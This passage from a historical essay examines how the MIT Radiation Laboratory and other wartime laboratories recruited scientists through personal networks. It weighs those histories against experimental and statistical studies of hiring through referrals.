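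This is a small convenience sample. Even if the five had been chosen at random, three out of five would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. None of them joined after 1942, so their accounts don't show how the laboratory hired in the last three years of the war, when its methods may have been different. All five were scientists or engineers, who made up less than a third of the employees in 1945.

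Interviewing survivors also favours people who were young in 1941 and so had recent teachers to follow. The 1991 interviews took place at an anniversary gathering, and people who had arrived with friends and stayed in touch were probably more likely to attend than people who had answered a notice, disliked the place and left. Both biases would make personal recruitment look more common than it was.

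People can also forget a connection or not think to mention it. Lawson, who solved the antenna switch problem, earned his doctorate at Michigan at about the same time as Tape. They may well have known each other, but Tape mentioned only Bacher.

The spread of recruitment beyond cyclotron work is clearer among the five. Herb had worked on electrostatic generators and Rollefson on the infrared spectra of molecules. Neher was an expert on extremely fine quartz fibres. A physicist was likely to trust the colleague in the next office whatever their subject, so each step could extend recruiting into a different part of physics. At least among these five, recruiting seldom reached outside universities.

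### Who held the senior posts

DuBridge remained director throughout, and Rabi, one of the founders, ran the research division. They and the heads of the other divisions sat on a steering committee that met weekly and grew to about twenty people, only a few of them from MIT.

Below them, nuclear physicists led several of the main groups. Milton White, who had set up Princeton's cyclotron, led the pulse modulator group and was Stever's first chief. Louis Turner, also from Princeton, was in charge of receivers by 1943. Bacher led the work on indicators, and Rabi's group had worked on magnetrons. Members of the nuclear physics network thus led, at one time or another, at least four of the seven kinds of work that the founders had divided among themselves in November 1940. Turner and Bacher may have arrived slightly too late to count as founders, but Lawrence and DuBridge knew them before the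 laboratory existed.

Rollefson's first chief, Lawson, was younger than he was. Rollefson had been a university physicist for more than ten years, but he admired Lawson's ability and did not complain. Joining early had evidently given Lawson a lead that an older man could not make up, though Lawson's work on the antenna switch would have earned him promotion anyway.

Later recruits also rose to senior positions. Jerome Wiesner, an electrical engineer who came in 1942, served on the steering committee, according to AIP. Marshall became the first head of the laboratory's British branch in 1943. It is unclear whether to count him as an engineer or a physicist, because Moose had him as a professor while studying for an engineering degree, but Stever called him a physicist. Frank Gaffney, an engineer with industry experience, ran the group that built test equipment.

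Four of the nine founders whose careers can be traced, McMillan, Alvarez, Bainbridge and Ramsey, had left by about the end of 1943. Bacher's departure opened another post. These departures suggest that the founders did not intend to keep the senior jobs for themselves, although other war projects were the reason they left.

The case that early staff had a lasting influence on hiring is strongest at the very top. DuBridge and Rabi stayed, and Loomis joined them within weeks of the first arrivals, so all three could influence hiring for the whole war. In the middle ranks, arriving early helped, but people who came a year or two later could still advance.

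### Was it still "a physicist's world"?

In a 1991 interview, the IEEE History Center asked Moose about Guerlac's description of the laboratory. Moose said he was sensitive about being an electrical engineer, though he felt that his colleagues accepted him as one and valued his work. Most of them had trained as physicists, and he said he "became more and more of a physicist" over the years. He also remembered a biologist who did a marvellous job as a physicist, and some people with a background in chemistry who expected everyone else to think like chemists.

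Moose's account supports a milder version of Guerlac's claim. Nobody kept engineers out or treated them badly, but Moose measured people's success, including the biologist's, by how much like physicists they had become. Rollefson noticed no division between physicists and engineers, perhaps because nearly everybody around him was a physicist. He admitted that he always thought of the whole staff as physicists, though he knew some weren't.

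O'Neal learned what an engineer could add. He had already released his first design, a set for testing other radars, to a small manufacturer when he thought of an improvement and asked Gaffney to add another position to a switch. Gaffney was horrified, because the design was in production. Gaffney also sent him to try the equipment on a Navy aircraft at Quonset Point, Rhode Island, in ten-degree weather. O'Neal said he learned so much in half an hour that he decided to redesign the whole thing.

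The redesign came partly from the laboratory's university habits. At an evening seminar, the theorist Hans Bethe remarked on how microwaves leak through a hole between two metal pipes. O'Neal saw that this could let a technician sample a radar's signal without holding a horn in the wind in front of the aircraft. He went back to the laboratory at midnight and had a working device by morning. To build it, he needed both Bethe's theory and Gaffney's trip to Quonset Point.

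The founders probably made the laboratory feel like a university physics department. Moose, who worked at Bell Laboratories afterwards, thought the Radiation Laboratory was more like a university than Bell was, with informal assignments and easy conversation between ranks. Rollefson liked that his superiors gave a man a problem and then left him alone. DuBridge and Rabi had spent their careers in universities, and so had most of the people they hired.

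It is less certain that physicists stayed in the majority because of the founders. O'Neal pointed out that there were hardly any microwave engineers to hire. Given that shortage, any director might well have ended up with a similar staff. Rollefson offers some evidence for this. He said that the people he met at Terman's radar-jamming laboratory were physicists who already knew many of his colleagues, even though Terman was an engineer.

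The choice of founders probably affected which physicists came more than whether physicists came at all. Without Bacher, Tape would probably have gone into war work elsewhere, perhaps on the bomb project with the rest of his group, and MIT would have found a different nuclear physicist to work on its indicators.

### Recruiting beyond physics

By Baxter's count, the staff came from 69 academic institutions by 1945, many more than the circle of cyclotron laboratories Lawrence had started from. But Amherst, which lost a professor, counts the same in that total as Illinois, which lost about ten people, so most of the laboratory's scientists could still have come from a dozen institutions.

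There were also not enough physicists. If all 1,189 scientists and engineers had been physicists, the laboratory would have employed more than one in six of the 6,800 counted in the 1941 survey. Buderi lists recruits from physiology, political science, architecture, music, optics, mathematics, anthropology and astronomy. Optics, mathematics and astronomy are close to physics, but the others show that the laboratory had begun to value general ability over training in the subject. It is unclear how many there were or who proposed them. A physicist who trusted a friend in the music department could have recruited him the way Bacher recruited Tape.

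New kinds of work also required new people. In 1941 William Barrow, an MIT professor of electrical engineering and microwave expert, started a radar school for officers. He took Stever, a recent arrival, from White's group, along with a young engineering instructor, a specialist in radar displays and a science writer from Bell Laboratories. Barrow chose a more varied staff than Lawrence had because teaching officers required people who could explain radar as well as design it.

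Women were the largest group of employees whom the founders could not have recruited through their contacts. In August 1945, the 1,407 women outside the scientific staff were 36 per cent of all employees. Guerlac says that by the end of the war about as many women worked in technical jobs traditionally held by men as in secretarial and clerical jobs. If nearly all of the 1,407 did one or the other, about 700 were in technical work. The laboratory trained many of them itself, so it did not need recruits who already had the skills or knew someone on the staff.

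Far fewer women joined the research staff. Small State Big History, a local history site, describes one who completed a master's degree in physics in 1944 and started at the laboratory that July. MIT Black History's *radiation lab group 23 1945* reports that MIT recruited more Black and women research staff for its wartime units between 1940 and 1945. It also names two women, Lauretta Reid and Louise Gaskins, in a portrait of the group that maintained equipment at the laboratory's airfield. All the known founders were men, so even a few women scientists would have been an increase.

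The Laboratory trained hundreds of women for technical work largely because the draft was taking away male technicians, draftsmen and mechanics. The founders had not planned this, and there is no reason to think they would have done it in peacetime.

The draft could also lead young scientists to join the Radiation Laboratory. Moose had a low draft number, and the Navy had rejected him for officer training because he wore glasses. His draft board offered to find him a job at a naval yard, designing the electrical conduits between the compartments of a battleship. He thought the Radiation Laboratory sounded much more interesting, though he had not yet heard of radar. When he went to tell the board his choice, he had to ask whether its members were cleared to hear secret information, and they said they were not.

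Because the laboratory had hired so many young men, it had to keep them from being drafted. In the spring of 1944 the state director of the draft in Massachusetts demanded fifty of them. Compton protested to the Under Secretary of War, Robert Patterson, that morale was at "an all-time low" and that the draft accounted for nine-tenths of his best colleagues' worry. Stewart thought losing the fifty would have disrupted a substantial part of the work, though they equalled only about 4 per cent of the scientific staff the laboratory had a year later. The threat also worried many more than fifty people. Bush intervened, and the men stayed.

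### The placement office

When the war ended, Wheeler Loomis had to find positions for staff rather than recruit them, so he assigned Tape and one other person to a placement office. Tape helped people who wanted to return to graduate school or find a university post. He was on leave from Cornell and could have gone back, but he went to Illinois because he liked Loomis, who was returning to head the physics department there, and because friends from the radar years were on its staff.

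Lee Haworth, one of those friends, had worked with Tape on indicators. Haworth soon left Illinois for Brookhaven, a new national laboratory on Long Island, and became its director. He asked Tape to follow him in 1950, first as his assistant and then as his deputy. When ETHW's interviewer asked how much his Radiation Laboratory friendships had mattered to his career, Tape answered, "about 110 percent". He said that only one member of the old cyclotron group at Cornell ever went back.

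## How other wartime laboratories recruited

John Cockcroft, who helped bring the magnetron to Washington in 1940, had moved nuclear physicists into radar in Britain a year before Lawrence did so in the United States. After 1940, other American laboratories needed scientists too, and several wanted the people Lawrence had sent to MIT.

### Britain before the war

Cockcroft was a senior physicist at the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge. Robert Watson-Watt, who led Britain's early radar work, told him about the work roughly a year before the war, according to a short biography by Penley (2011). Watson-Watt also persuaded him to release his most senior researcher, W. B. Lewis, to manage the research programme at Bawdsey Manor on the Suffolk coast.

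In July and August 1939 Cockcroft arranged for about 80 researchers from the Cavendish and other universities to go to the Chain Home radar stations, which covered the east and south coasts. They went to learn how the equipment worked so that they could look after it if war broke out.

The British group of 80 physicists was nearly three times the size of MIT's founding cohort, but it was joining a system that already worked, whereas Lawrence's recruits had to build one. Penley does not say how many of the 80 had worked on nuclear physics. Some of them later designed radar, and Cockcroft helped build a coastal set that detected low-flying aircraft at 70 miles. The Royal Air Force asked for more sets based on it.

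Bernard Lovell, who studied cosmic rays at Manchester, was among the university scientists who went to Bawdsey. He told Web of Stories, an archive of recorded interviews, that he reluctantly covered his cloud chamber with a dust sheet and drove there in August 1939 with no idea what he would find.

Patrick Blackett, Lovell's professor, had supported radar for years as a member of Henry Tizard's committee on air defence. Lovell told Web of Stories that when Blackett was away, people at Manchester had assumed he was at physics conferences. When war came, Lovell became a junior scientific officer at £300 a year and joined the airborne radar group under Edward Bowen, who later went to America with Cockcroft.

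The British also had formal ways of finding scientists, including a Central Register that listed the expertise of some 7,000 (International Churchill Society, 2022). *Memoirs of a Boffin* recounts a young man's interview for radar work, apparently in 1939, with Watson-Watt and C. P. Snow, a novelist who advised the government on choosing scientists. They took the candidate's academic record for granted and asked about electronics and instrument design, which he had largely learned at home.

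Those questions would have picked out a radio amateur like James Lawson. Nobody who described joining the Radiation Laboratory in 1940 mentioned being asked them.

The Americans almost certainly knew that the British had used university physicists. DuBridge and Alvarez both remembered British influence on the choice of staff. They were recalling this many years later, but Lawrence had plenty of chances to hear about the British practice at the time.

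*The Tizard Mission*, an online history, reproduces a photograph that Cockcroft took at Tuxedo Park, dated 12 October 1940, six days before the Microwave Committee chose MIT. It shows Lawrence, Loomis, Bowles and Bowen at a meeting to plan the new laboratory. Lawrence could have asked Cockcroft there how the British had recruited their staff. It is unclear how much difference the answer would have made, since Lawrence would probably have recruited nuclear physicists he knew anyway.

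Cockcroft's success in recruiting left the Cavendish short of staff. A. P. French, who was at Cambridge during the war, remembered that many of its best-known physicists vanished. G. F. C. Searle, who was about 80, came out of retirement on his own initiative to run the first-year laboratory classes.

### McMillan's move to San Diego

In the summer of 1941, Lawrence moved Edwin McMillan to the underwater sound laboratory in San Diego, which was set up to improve submarine detection. The University of California ran the laboratory under contract on a Navy site. Seidel puts its staff at about 600.

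McMillan told AIP that Lawrence described the submarine problem as very serious and said the radar laboratory was going well. McMillan left his flight tests at MIT on 5 August. He mentioned only Lawrence as having a part in the decision. Lawrence was involved in overseeing both laboratories, so he could take staff from one to fill a gap in the other.

Most of McMillan's new colleagues came from outside nuclear physics. He remembered many electrical engineers from Hollywood, some Texans, staff from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, and a spectroscopist from Berkeley. Franz Kurie was one of the few cyclotron builders, having been responsible for the machine at Indiana. McMillan did not say who had recruited the Hollywood engineers. The first director, Vern Knudsen, was an acoustics expert at the university's Los Angeles campus, so he may well have known some of them.

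Lawrence also gave McMillan his first project, a device called the polyscope. It was meant to send sound in several slightly different directions and combine the echoes into a picture. McMillan spent a long time on it and never got a good enough picture. Differences in water temperature bend a beam of sound, and fish and suspended matter scatter it.

McMillan's own idea worked better. Sonar operators normally needed a real submarine to practise on, so he and a colleague, Bill Myers, put a receiver and a transmitter in a float about six feet long that a ship could tow. The float picked up the operator's sound pulse and sent it back strongly enough to pass for a submarine's echo. The hard part was keeping the receiver from detecting the transmitter beside it. McMillan later learned that the Navy had used the device in training.

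Lawrence's long acquaintance with physicists helped him choose a capable person in McMillan, but it gave him no special insight into sonar, and he was wrong about the polyscope.

### Radio engineers at Harvard

In 1942, Vannevar Bush chose Frederick Terman, his former student, to direct the Radio Research Laboratory at Harvard, which worked on radar jamming. Terman had previously run a department of about five people, and the new laboratory grew to about 800.

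Terman could not recruit the way Lawrence had. Villard, a Stanford colleague, wrote in the memoir *Frederick Emmons Terman* that a great many physicists had already signed up for radar or the atomic bomb, and that the rules expressly forbade Terman to approach them. Salisbury (1991) recalled in *Winfield Salisbury Remembers Frederick E. Terman* that Bush picked Terman partly because Terman could draw on radio engineers much as DuBridge had drawn on young physicists.

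Terman had spent years getting to know radio engineers. While writing his textbooks, he asked the chief engineers of radio companies which designs they actually used, and in return he kept them in touch with his best students. Villard calls him "a sort of one-man employment agency". He had also been president of the Institute of Radio Engineers, the profession's national society. Lawrence had earned similar goodwill by sending people drawings of his cyclotron and finding them fellowships.

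Terman drew mainly on radio engineers. Villard reports that many came from prominent industrial laboratories, including some in broadcasting, that had not yet become involved in war work. The staff also included a few atomic physicists and two well-known astronomers. Ragnar Rollefson, who visited from MIT, remembered meeting physicists, but he may have dealt mostly with the few who were there. Villard and Salisbury agree on where Terman looked for staff, though both admired him and neither gives a count by profession.

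This weakens one defence of Lawrence's choice. If Terman could find good radio engineers in 1942 at firms with no war work, Lawrence could probably have found some in 1940, had he known whom to ask. But they would have been harder to persuade before Pearl Harbor, and few would have known anything about microwaves.

Terman took the job on one condition, that he could have an able microwave specialist from MIT. On the advice of William Hansen, a physicist friend from Stanford, he asked for Winfield Salisbury, the radio engineer from the Berkeley laboratory, who by 1942 was running a large group at MIT. Salisbury recalled that DuBridge seemed startled by the request, then said Terman could have Salisbury if he could persuade him. Salisbury took charge of four of the new laboratory's divisions. Though an engineer himself, he came from Lawrence's circle and was the main exception to Terman's reliance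 on radio engineers.

McMillan, who had left for San Diego before the Harvard laboratory existed, told AIP that the two laboratories deliberately had no communication, because people designing jammers should not know everything about the radar they are trying to jam. But Salisbury almost certainly took his knowledge of radar with him when he changed employers.

Terman's staff had trouble getting their designs into production, just as the physicists at MIT did. Villard says that research engineers tended to keep improving a device until nobody could manufacture it in time. Following MIT's example, Terman set up a transition office to follow each piece of equipment from prototype to field use. MIT's production problems therefore probably came less from hiring physicists than from leaving research staff to design things for manufacture.

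### Oppenheimer's search for people who already had jobs

The Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the atomic bomb, began as research scattered among several universities. John Manley, an Illinois physicist, travelled between them to coordinate experiments on fast neutrons while Robert Oppenheimer directed the theoretical work from Berkeley. Seidel quotes Manley as recalling that they needed only about a month to see that this arrangement was impossible. The founders at MIT had abandoned their own plan for scattered work even faster.

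In September 1942 McMillan went to Chicago for a meeting to plan a single laboratory. Lawrence took him aside and said they would make him its director. McMillan doubted that even Lawrence could arrange this for someone so junior, and he knew that Lawrence made impetuous suggestions. General Leslie Groves, the Army officer in charge of the bomb project, wanted a director with enough prestige to attract other scientists. He chose Oppenheimer, although the scientists already on the project had little enthusiasm for the choice.

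Lawrence had wanted another cyclotron builder, like DuBridge, for the job, and he was surprised when Oppenheimer turned out to be very good at it. He had misjudged Oppenheimer despite knowing him for about fifteen years. That is a reason to be cautious about the idea that Lawrence could pick people reliably because he knew them well.

Oppenheimer wrote to James Conant on 2 November 1942 to ask for three more men and gave his reasons for wanting each of them. Nobody seems to have written down such reasons for MIT's recruits in 1940.

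Robert Bacher was Oppenheimer's "first choice, in priority and in importance". Bacher was at the Radiation Laboratory, but he already knew a good deal about the bomb project through work at Cornell. Oppenheimer praised his judgement as well as his physics, and wanted his help with equipment, staff and the design of the bomb laboratory. He thought Bacher was almost the only physicist in the country who could stand in for Enrico Fermi if Fermi had to stay in Chicago. He admitted that Bacher held a responsible position at MIT and that his release would be hard to get.

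The other two were Kurie, at San Diego, and Ray Herb, at MIT. Kurie would run the workshops and deal with the Army's purchasing officer. Herb had designed the two electrostatic generators at Wisconsin that Oppenheimer planned to requisition, and would move them to the new laboratory and run them. Unlike Lawrence in 1940, Oppenheimer was recruiting for particular jobs.

He told Conant that it would be "clearly inappropriate" for him to approach the men or their directors. By his own account, though, McMillan had already sounded Kurie out informally. Lawrence had by then sent McMillan to two laboratories, and McMillan was now recruiting for a third.

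According to the Nuclear Museum's *University Partners* (2014), Oppenheimer reported in January 1943 that Bacher was the only man he had approached who had agreed to come. The most important refusal came from Isidor Rabi. Oppenheimer offered him the post of associate director, according to the National Park Service, but he turned it down because he thought radar was critical to winning the war. Bacher remembered that many people at MIT thought it was crazy to take anyone off radar for a bomb that might not work.

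Groves's plan to make the scientists commissioned Army officers made recruiting harder still. *The Manhattan Project*, an online history of the bomb, reports that they objected and feared a chain of command would harm scientific decisions, and that the dispute reached a crisis over Bacher and Rabi. In February 1943 Conant and Groves promised that Los Alamos would stay civilian until at least January 1944. Bacher joined as head of experimental physics but submitted a resignation that would take effect if the Army took over. Rabi stayed at MIT and visited Los Alamos as a consultant.

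Bacher could bargain like this because he already had important war work. Few of the 1940 recruits did, and the NDRC was a civilian body, so they had less to bargain about.

### The Princeton group

Oppenheimer had an easier time recruiting a Princeton team led by Robert Wilson. The team had been trying to use a device called the isotron to separate the uranium isotope needed for a bomb. Lawrence, who was in charge of electromagnetic separation for the whole country, closed the project early in 1943 in favour of his own method. He had a conflict of interest, though he may well have been right about the isotron. He then recommended that Oppenheimer have "right of way" in hiring the staff.

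Wilson remembered his group as having "lots of spirit and technique, but nothing to do". McMillan interviewed each member to judge whether he was suitable for Los Alamos, and the group signed up together. None of the MIT recruits described so formal a check. Oppenheimer got a team that had worked together on a related problem and, unlike most of the people Lawrence had approached in 1940, already knew what the new laboratory was for.

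Nobody had told Henry Smyth, the Princeton professor responsible for the group. According to the Nuclear Museum, he protested to Conant, who decided that he would first go to the head of any organization "who was likely to kick". Oppenheimer would then approach the scientist, and if he hesitated, Conant or Groves would write to tell him how important the work was. Oppenheimer had asked for much the same procedure in his letter of November 1942, so Smyth's protest probably made Conant stricter about an existing arrangement.

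Even so, a determined employer could delay a physicist's release. The University of Illinois did not release Donald Kerst, who had invented an electron accelerator called the betatron, until August 1943.

Other teams came from Berkeley, Stanford and Purdue. Manley recruited experimentalists who had been measuring fast neutrons at several universities, and they were quite willing to continue that work in New Mexico. Many of the leading scientists were recent immigrants from Europe, unlike the known founders at MIT. Hans Bethe directed the theorists, Emilio Segrè brought a group from Berkeley, and Fermi came in 1944 to head his own division.

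### How far the laboratories can be compared

| Laboratory | Recruiting began | Main recruiter | Main source of staff | What the recruiter wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British radar stations | By summer 1939 | Cockcroft, Watson-Watt | The Cavendish and other universities | Physicists who could learn to maintain and improve radar |
| Radiation Laboratory, MIT | October 1940 | Lawrence | Nuclear physics laboratories | Experimenters he knew and could get quickly |
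| San Diego sound laboratory | 1941 | Lawrence, in McMillan's case | Film industry, Scripps, universities | Unclear |
| Radio Research Laboratory, Harvard | 1942 | Terman | Radio industry | Radio engineers, plus one microwave specialist |
| Los Alamos | Late 1942 | Oppenheimer, with help from Conant, McMillan and Manley | University teams and other war projects | People suited to particular jobs |

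All these laboratories recruited through personal ties, so none of them shows how a laboratory would have done without such ties. Britain comes closest because it used a register and interviews, but it also used recommendations from professors. Finding out whether formal selection worked better would require comparing the performance of recruits chosen that way with that of recruits found through personal ties.

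Harvard is the most informative comparison for MIT. Terman recruited much as Lawrence had, but from a different profession, and by most accounts his laboratory also succeeded. This suggests that having a recruiter with a wide and well-informed circle of acquaintances mattered more than whether those acquaintances were physicists. The comparison is not conclusive, because Terman started with MIT's results, a specialist from MIT and a country already at war, and because jamming radar is a different problem from building it.

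The Radiation Laboratory recruited quickly in good part because it started early. In 1940 Lawrence had to persuade a physicist and, at most, the university or company that would lose him. Two years later, Oppenheimer often needed the consent of another war laboratory. Bacher, for example, had already left Cornell for the Radiation Laboratory when Oppenheimer asked for him. Lawrence could not have recruited as quickly in 1942 with the same contacts.

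Money and living conditions differed too. Officials told the University of California to expect no more than 250 people at Los Alamos and up to $7.5 million a year, many times the Radiation Laboratory's initial budget. But recruits to Los Alamos had to move to a remote mesa where censors opened their mail, while McMillan had lived in a Cambridge hotel during his time at MIT.

The laboratories also shared so many people that their successes cannot be treated as separate. McMillan, Alvarez, Bainbridge and Ramsey went on to work at Los Alamos. Edward Condon, who was working on microwave radar, said in an interview with the American Institute of Physics that Oppenheimer asked him to join too. Salisbury wrote in his recollections, published by the Arizona museum SMECC, that he found many old friends at Los Alamos when he visited in 1945. Alvarez and McMillan met him, and Alvarez showed him round,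 as he had when Salisbury first arrived at MIT.

If these people were unusually able, they would have helped any laboratory, however it recruited them. Historians have also written most about the laboratories that succeeded. Wilson's group at Princeton was close-knit and capable, but Lawrence cancelled its project. Other groups of friends must have worked on projects that came to nothing, and few of them were then recruited by someone like Oppenheimer.

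## What experiments and statistics show about hiring through personal ties

Researchers cannot tell from the histories of the wartime laboratories whether personal ties helped. They have to compare people who did the same work, some of whom had been recommended and some of whom had not.

Ordinary personnel records make it hard to compare referral hires with other employees, and studies that rely on these records disagree. *Why the Referential Treatment?* (Pallais and Sands, 2016) reviews several. Castilla (2005) found that referral hires at a call centre did better than their colleagues, while Blau (1990) found that referral hires among bank tellers did worse. Burks and colleagues studied nine firms in three industries and found little difference on most measures, though referral hires were less likely to leave.

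All three results could be right even if recommendations always contain useful information. An employer who trusts a recommendation will accept a thinner record from a referred applicant than from a stranger. Once hired, the two may perform equally well, so comparing their performance may not show whether the recommendation was informative. A historian would face the same difficulty even with complete staff files from the Radiation Laboratory.

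Hiring through a tie might work for three main reasons. The referrer may know about qualities that do not appear on paper. His reputation may be at stake, which could lead him to choose more carefully or the recruit to work harder. Or friends may work better together. The reason matters because an employer can use a test or a trial period in place of the referrer's knowledge, but cannot use a test to create friendship.

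### What referrers know

Pallais and Sands avoided the problem by hiring workers themselves, in the Philippines in the first half of 2013, through oDesk (now Upwork), an online marketplace for remote work. They asked experienced workers to recommend others, invited those people and a random sample of strangers to apply, and hired every applicant who asked for $3 an hour or less. They excluded anyone who had ever worked in the same room as the referrer. According to J-PAL's research summary, *The Effect of Referrals in an Online Labor Market*, 1,266 people took part in three experiments.

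Pallais and Sands hired 255 referred workers and 180 workers without referrals to visit an airline website every other day for 12 days and answer six questions about the flights. Four months later, they set up a second firm under another name and offered all 435 a different job, reporting on three musicians' Twitter accounts for five days. The referrers had no connection with the second firm, so if the referred workers still did better there, the reason could not be that their referrers were helping or watching them.

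Referred workers did better than strangers in the second job. Of the 265 people who took it, referred workers submitted their work on 76 per cent of days and strangers on about 66 per cent. When the job ended, 82 per cent of the referred workers applied to continue, against about 62 per cent of the strangers. These gaps barely changed when Pallais and Sands allowed for experience, earnings, ratings, test results and education, so the referrers must have known something that an employer could not read in a profile.

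Referrals seem to have identified reliable workers rather than workers who were better at the task. Pallais and Sands counted missing answers as wrong, so their accuracy scores mix reliability with skill. Dividing each group's accuracy by its submission rate roughly separates the two. By this measure, strangers did the work as well as referred workers when they submitted it. In the Twitter job, 48 per cent of referred workers' answers were correct, compared with 50 per cent of strangers' answers. In the airline job, the figures were about 85 and 86 per cent.

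This limits what we can learn about MIT from the experiment. Lawrence had little reason to fear that McMillan or Alvarez would fail to turn up. He needed people who could solve unfamiliar problems, and the oDesk tasks hardly tested that. Burks and colleagues provide somewhat closer evidence from high-technology firms, where referral hires produced more patents than other staff. But the comparison includes only people the firms chose to hire, a weakness of all personnel records.

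The quality of a recommendation also depended on who made it. Reliable oDesk workers tended to recommend reliable people, while the least reliable fifth of referrers recommended people who did worse than strangers. Referrers who knew someone well tended to recommend people with less experience and fewer degrees, who then did better than their profiles suggested. Andy Longacre, whom Alvarez brought to MIT from a preparatory school, fits this description.

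Pallais and Sands also describe a study of oDesk by Stanton and Thomas, which found that belonging to an agency, a group of workers who often know one another offline, helped inexperienced workers get hired but mattered less once they had ratings from employers. By analogy, Rabi's recommendation would have mattered more for Norman Ramsey, who was just starting his first teaching job, than Lawrence's did for Rabi, whose work any physicist could look up.

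Horton studied recommendations that oDesk itself sent to randomly chosen employers. The employers hired more of the recommended workers, but these workers were no more successful than others. A recommendation can evidently get someone hired even when it contains no useful information about them.

Being referred accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in whether people submitted their work, so even a good recommendation did little to predict how one person would perform. An average gain of ten percentage points is valuable over hundreds of hires, but luck could easily hide it over thirty.

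### Reputation

During the airline job, Pallais and Sands randomly chose some referrers to receive a daily report on the person they had recommended. The researchers hinted that the referrer's own promotion would depend on it and told the recruit that the referrer was watching. They assured the other recruits that their referrers would never see the results.

Many referrers took the reports seriously and apologized when their recruits missed a day. But the recruits they watched submitted work only 3.6 percentage points more often than the others. Given the margin of error, the true effect could be between about five points worse and twelve points better, so the result neither establishes an effect nor rules one out.

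The experiment tested only whether recruits work harder to protect a referrer. Pallais and Sands mentioned the reports after the referrers had already named people, so fear of embarrassment could not have influenced whom they chose. Beaman and Magruder tested that choice in 2012 and, as Pallais and Sands summarize it, found that employees recommended better workers when they expected their own pay to depend on how those workers performed. The employees had money at stake rather than reputation, but people evidently can choose more carefully when they have something to lose.

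In an experiment by Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2023), a grocery chain randomly assigned its stores referral programmes with bonuses of different sizes. Larger bonuses brought in more referrals, but of lower quality. Having a programme still reduced staff turnover by 15 per cent, mainly because employees who had not been referred also stayed longer in those stores. Comparing referred employees with their colleagues in the same store would have missed this benefit. The best-supported explanation is that staff liked having a say in hiring.

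Reputation probably mattered far more among physicists in 1940 than on oDesk, where the referrers' previous jobs had averaged 81 working hours. Bacher could expect to keep meeting Tape, and the colleagues who had to work with Tape, for the rest of his career. Pallais and Sands accept that pressure from referrers may be important in jobs where people care more about their long-term standing. Their result is therefore weak evidence about whether Lawrence's recruits worked harder for his sake.

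### Friends working together

The third experiment had 282 referrers, the 282 people they had recommended, and 94 strangers. They worked in pairs to write slogans encouraging people to wear seat belts, look after their teeth and get vaccinated against flu. Each partner received an information sheet with a different requirement. For the seat belt slogan, the two requirements were exactly three words and capital letters. The partners could satisfy both only by talking in a chat box, and they then each had to submit the same slogan.

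Every referred worker did one task with her own referrer and another with a stranger who had referred someone else, so differences in ability between friends and strangers cannot explain the results. The last column controls for differences in the workers' profiles.

| Outcome | With somebody else's referrer | With her own referrer |
|---|---|---|
| Both partners submitted work | 73% | 83% |
| They gave the same answer to a question with no correct answer | 50% | 78% |
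| They submitted the same slogan | 34% | 71% |
| They submitted the same slogan and it met both requirements | 14% | 25% |

These are the largest effects in the three experiments, and they support the idea that friends work better together. Similarity did not explain the result, since pairs who shared a sex, a home city or a past employer, or who charged similar wages, did no better than other pairs. Friends talked more and spent longer on the task, but they performed better even after Pallais and Sands controlled for those differences.

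The friends were much better at agreeing than at getting the slogan right. Among pairs who agreed on a slogan, about 42 per cent of strangers met both requirements, compared with about 35 per cent of friends. Perhaps only the most careful strangers managed to agree, which would raise their success rate. Still, easy agreement has drawbacks as well as benefits in research. Only a comparison with outsiders revealed the MIT founders' mistake over crystal detectors, though there is no evidence that friendship caused it.

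Writing a slogan takes a few minutes, so the experiment cannot show what happens when friends work together for years. *Team Assembly Mechanisms Determine Collaboration Network Structure and Team Performance* (Guimerà, Uzzi and colleagues, 2005) looked at lasting collaborations, using records of 2,258 Broadway musicals and nearly 89,000 papers in social psychology, economics, ecology and astronomy.

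The model by Guimerà and colleagues builds one team at a time. Each place has a fixed probability of going to someone who has worked in the field before, and otherwise goes to a newcomer. If the team already has an experienced member, the next experienced person has a fixed probability of being a past collaborator of someone on the team, and otherwise may come from anywhere in the field. They estimated both probabilities from the records.

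When experienced people are rare, the model produces many small, unconnected groups. Once their share passes a certain level, most of the groups join into one large network. Across the five fields, the largest network included from 54 per cent of the people in economics to 92 per cent in astronomy. Repeat partnerships made up 16 per cent of the links within Broadway teams, 22 or 23 per cent in three of the sciences, and 39 per cent in astronomy.

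The makeup of research teams may be related to the quality of their work. In the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, the most cited of the seven social psychology journals, an author had a 56 per cent chance of being experienced. In the least cited, the chance was 26 per cent, and experienced authors returned to old partners more often than the model could reproduce. The more cited journals in economics and ecology also had more experienced authors. Guimerà and colleagues argue that repeat partners tend to draw on the same knowledge, so a team with a mixture of ties should have more new ideas.

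This evidence is much weaker than an experiment. Successful scientists can both attract experienced partners from elsewhere and publish in the best journals, so the mixture of partners may not be why their papers appear there. A journal's citation record is also a crude measure of any one paper in it.

If the pattern is real, it is rather favourable to Lawrence. The nine known founders at MIT were mostly experienced, and most had not worked together. Of the 36 possible pairs among them, only six had shared a laboratory, three pairs at Berkeley and three in Rabi's group at Columbia. Lawrence knew nearly everybody, but many of his recruits knew one another only slightly. If he had recruited one existing team, as Oppenheimer did with Robert Wilson's group at Princeton, the staff would have been more at ease with one another but less varied in their habits of work.

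### Speed and exclusion

Speed is the advantage of referrals most likely to carry over from oDesk to an urgent laboratory. Pallais and Sands gave people 48 hours to apply for a job. Within that time, 68 per cent of the people somebody had recommended applied, against 6 per cent of the strangers, a rate that would have left Lawrence without a staff.

Recommendations also save the employer the work of studying every applicant's record. Pallais and Sands used the airline results to simulate an employer who could hire only half the applicants. Hiring at random would give a workforce that submitted its work 71 per cent of the time. Hiring only referred applicants would raise this to 77.5 per cent, almost as high as the 78.5 per cent from choosing by profile alone. Using both would give 79.1 per cent.

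In the same simulation, an employer who used both kinds of information would hire 79 per cent of the referred applicants and only 9 per cent of the others. Yet the others submitted their work 63 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for referred workers. This modest average difference would keep out nearly all the applicants without referrals, including many who would have been good workers, even if the employer was neither prejudiced nor mistaken.

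Employers do not always use recommendations sensibly. Kramarz and Skans found that parents' wage growth fell sharply when their children were hired, which Pallais and Sands take as a sign that firms hire employees' children as a favour. Hoffman (2017), in *The value of hiring through employee referrals in developed countries*, also warns that hiring through referrals may disadvantage under-represented minorities and make staff alike in undesirable ways.

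How to help an able outsider depends on why recommendations work. If they work because they provide information about a candidate, a good test or a small piece of trial work should help the outsider. The British candidate whom Watson-Watt and Snow questioned about electronics had a chance like this to show his ability. If recommendations work because of friendship, a test will not remove the outsider's disadvantage, though the disadvantage may shrink once he has worked with the others for a while. The oDesk results suggest that both information and friendship matter.

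### Founders and later executives

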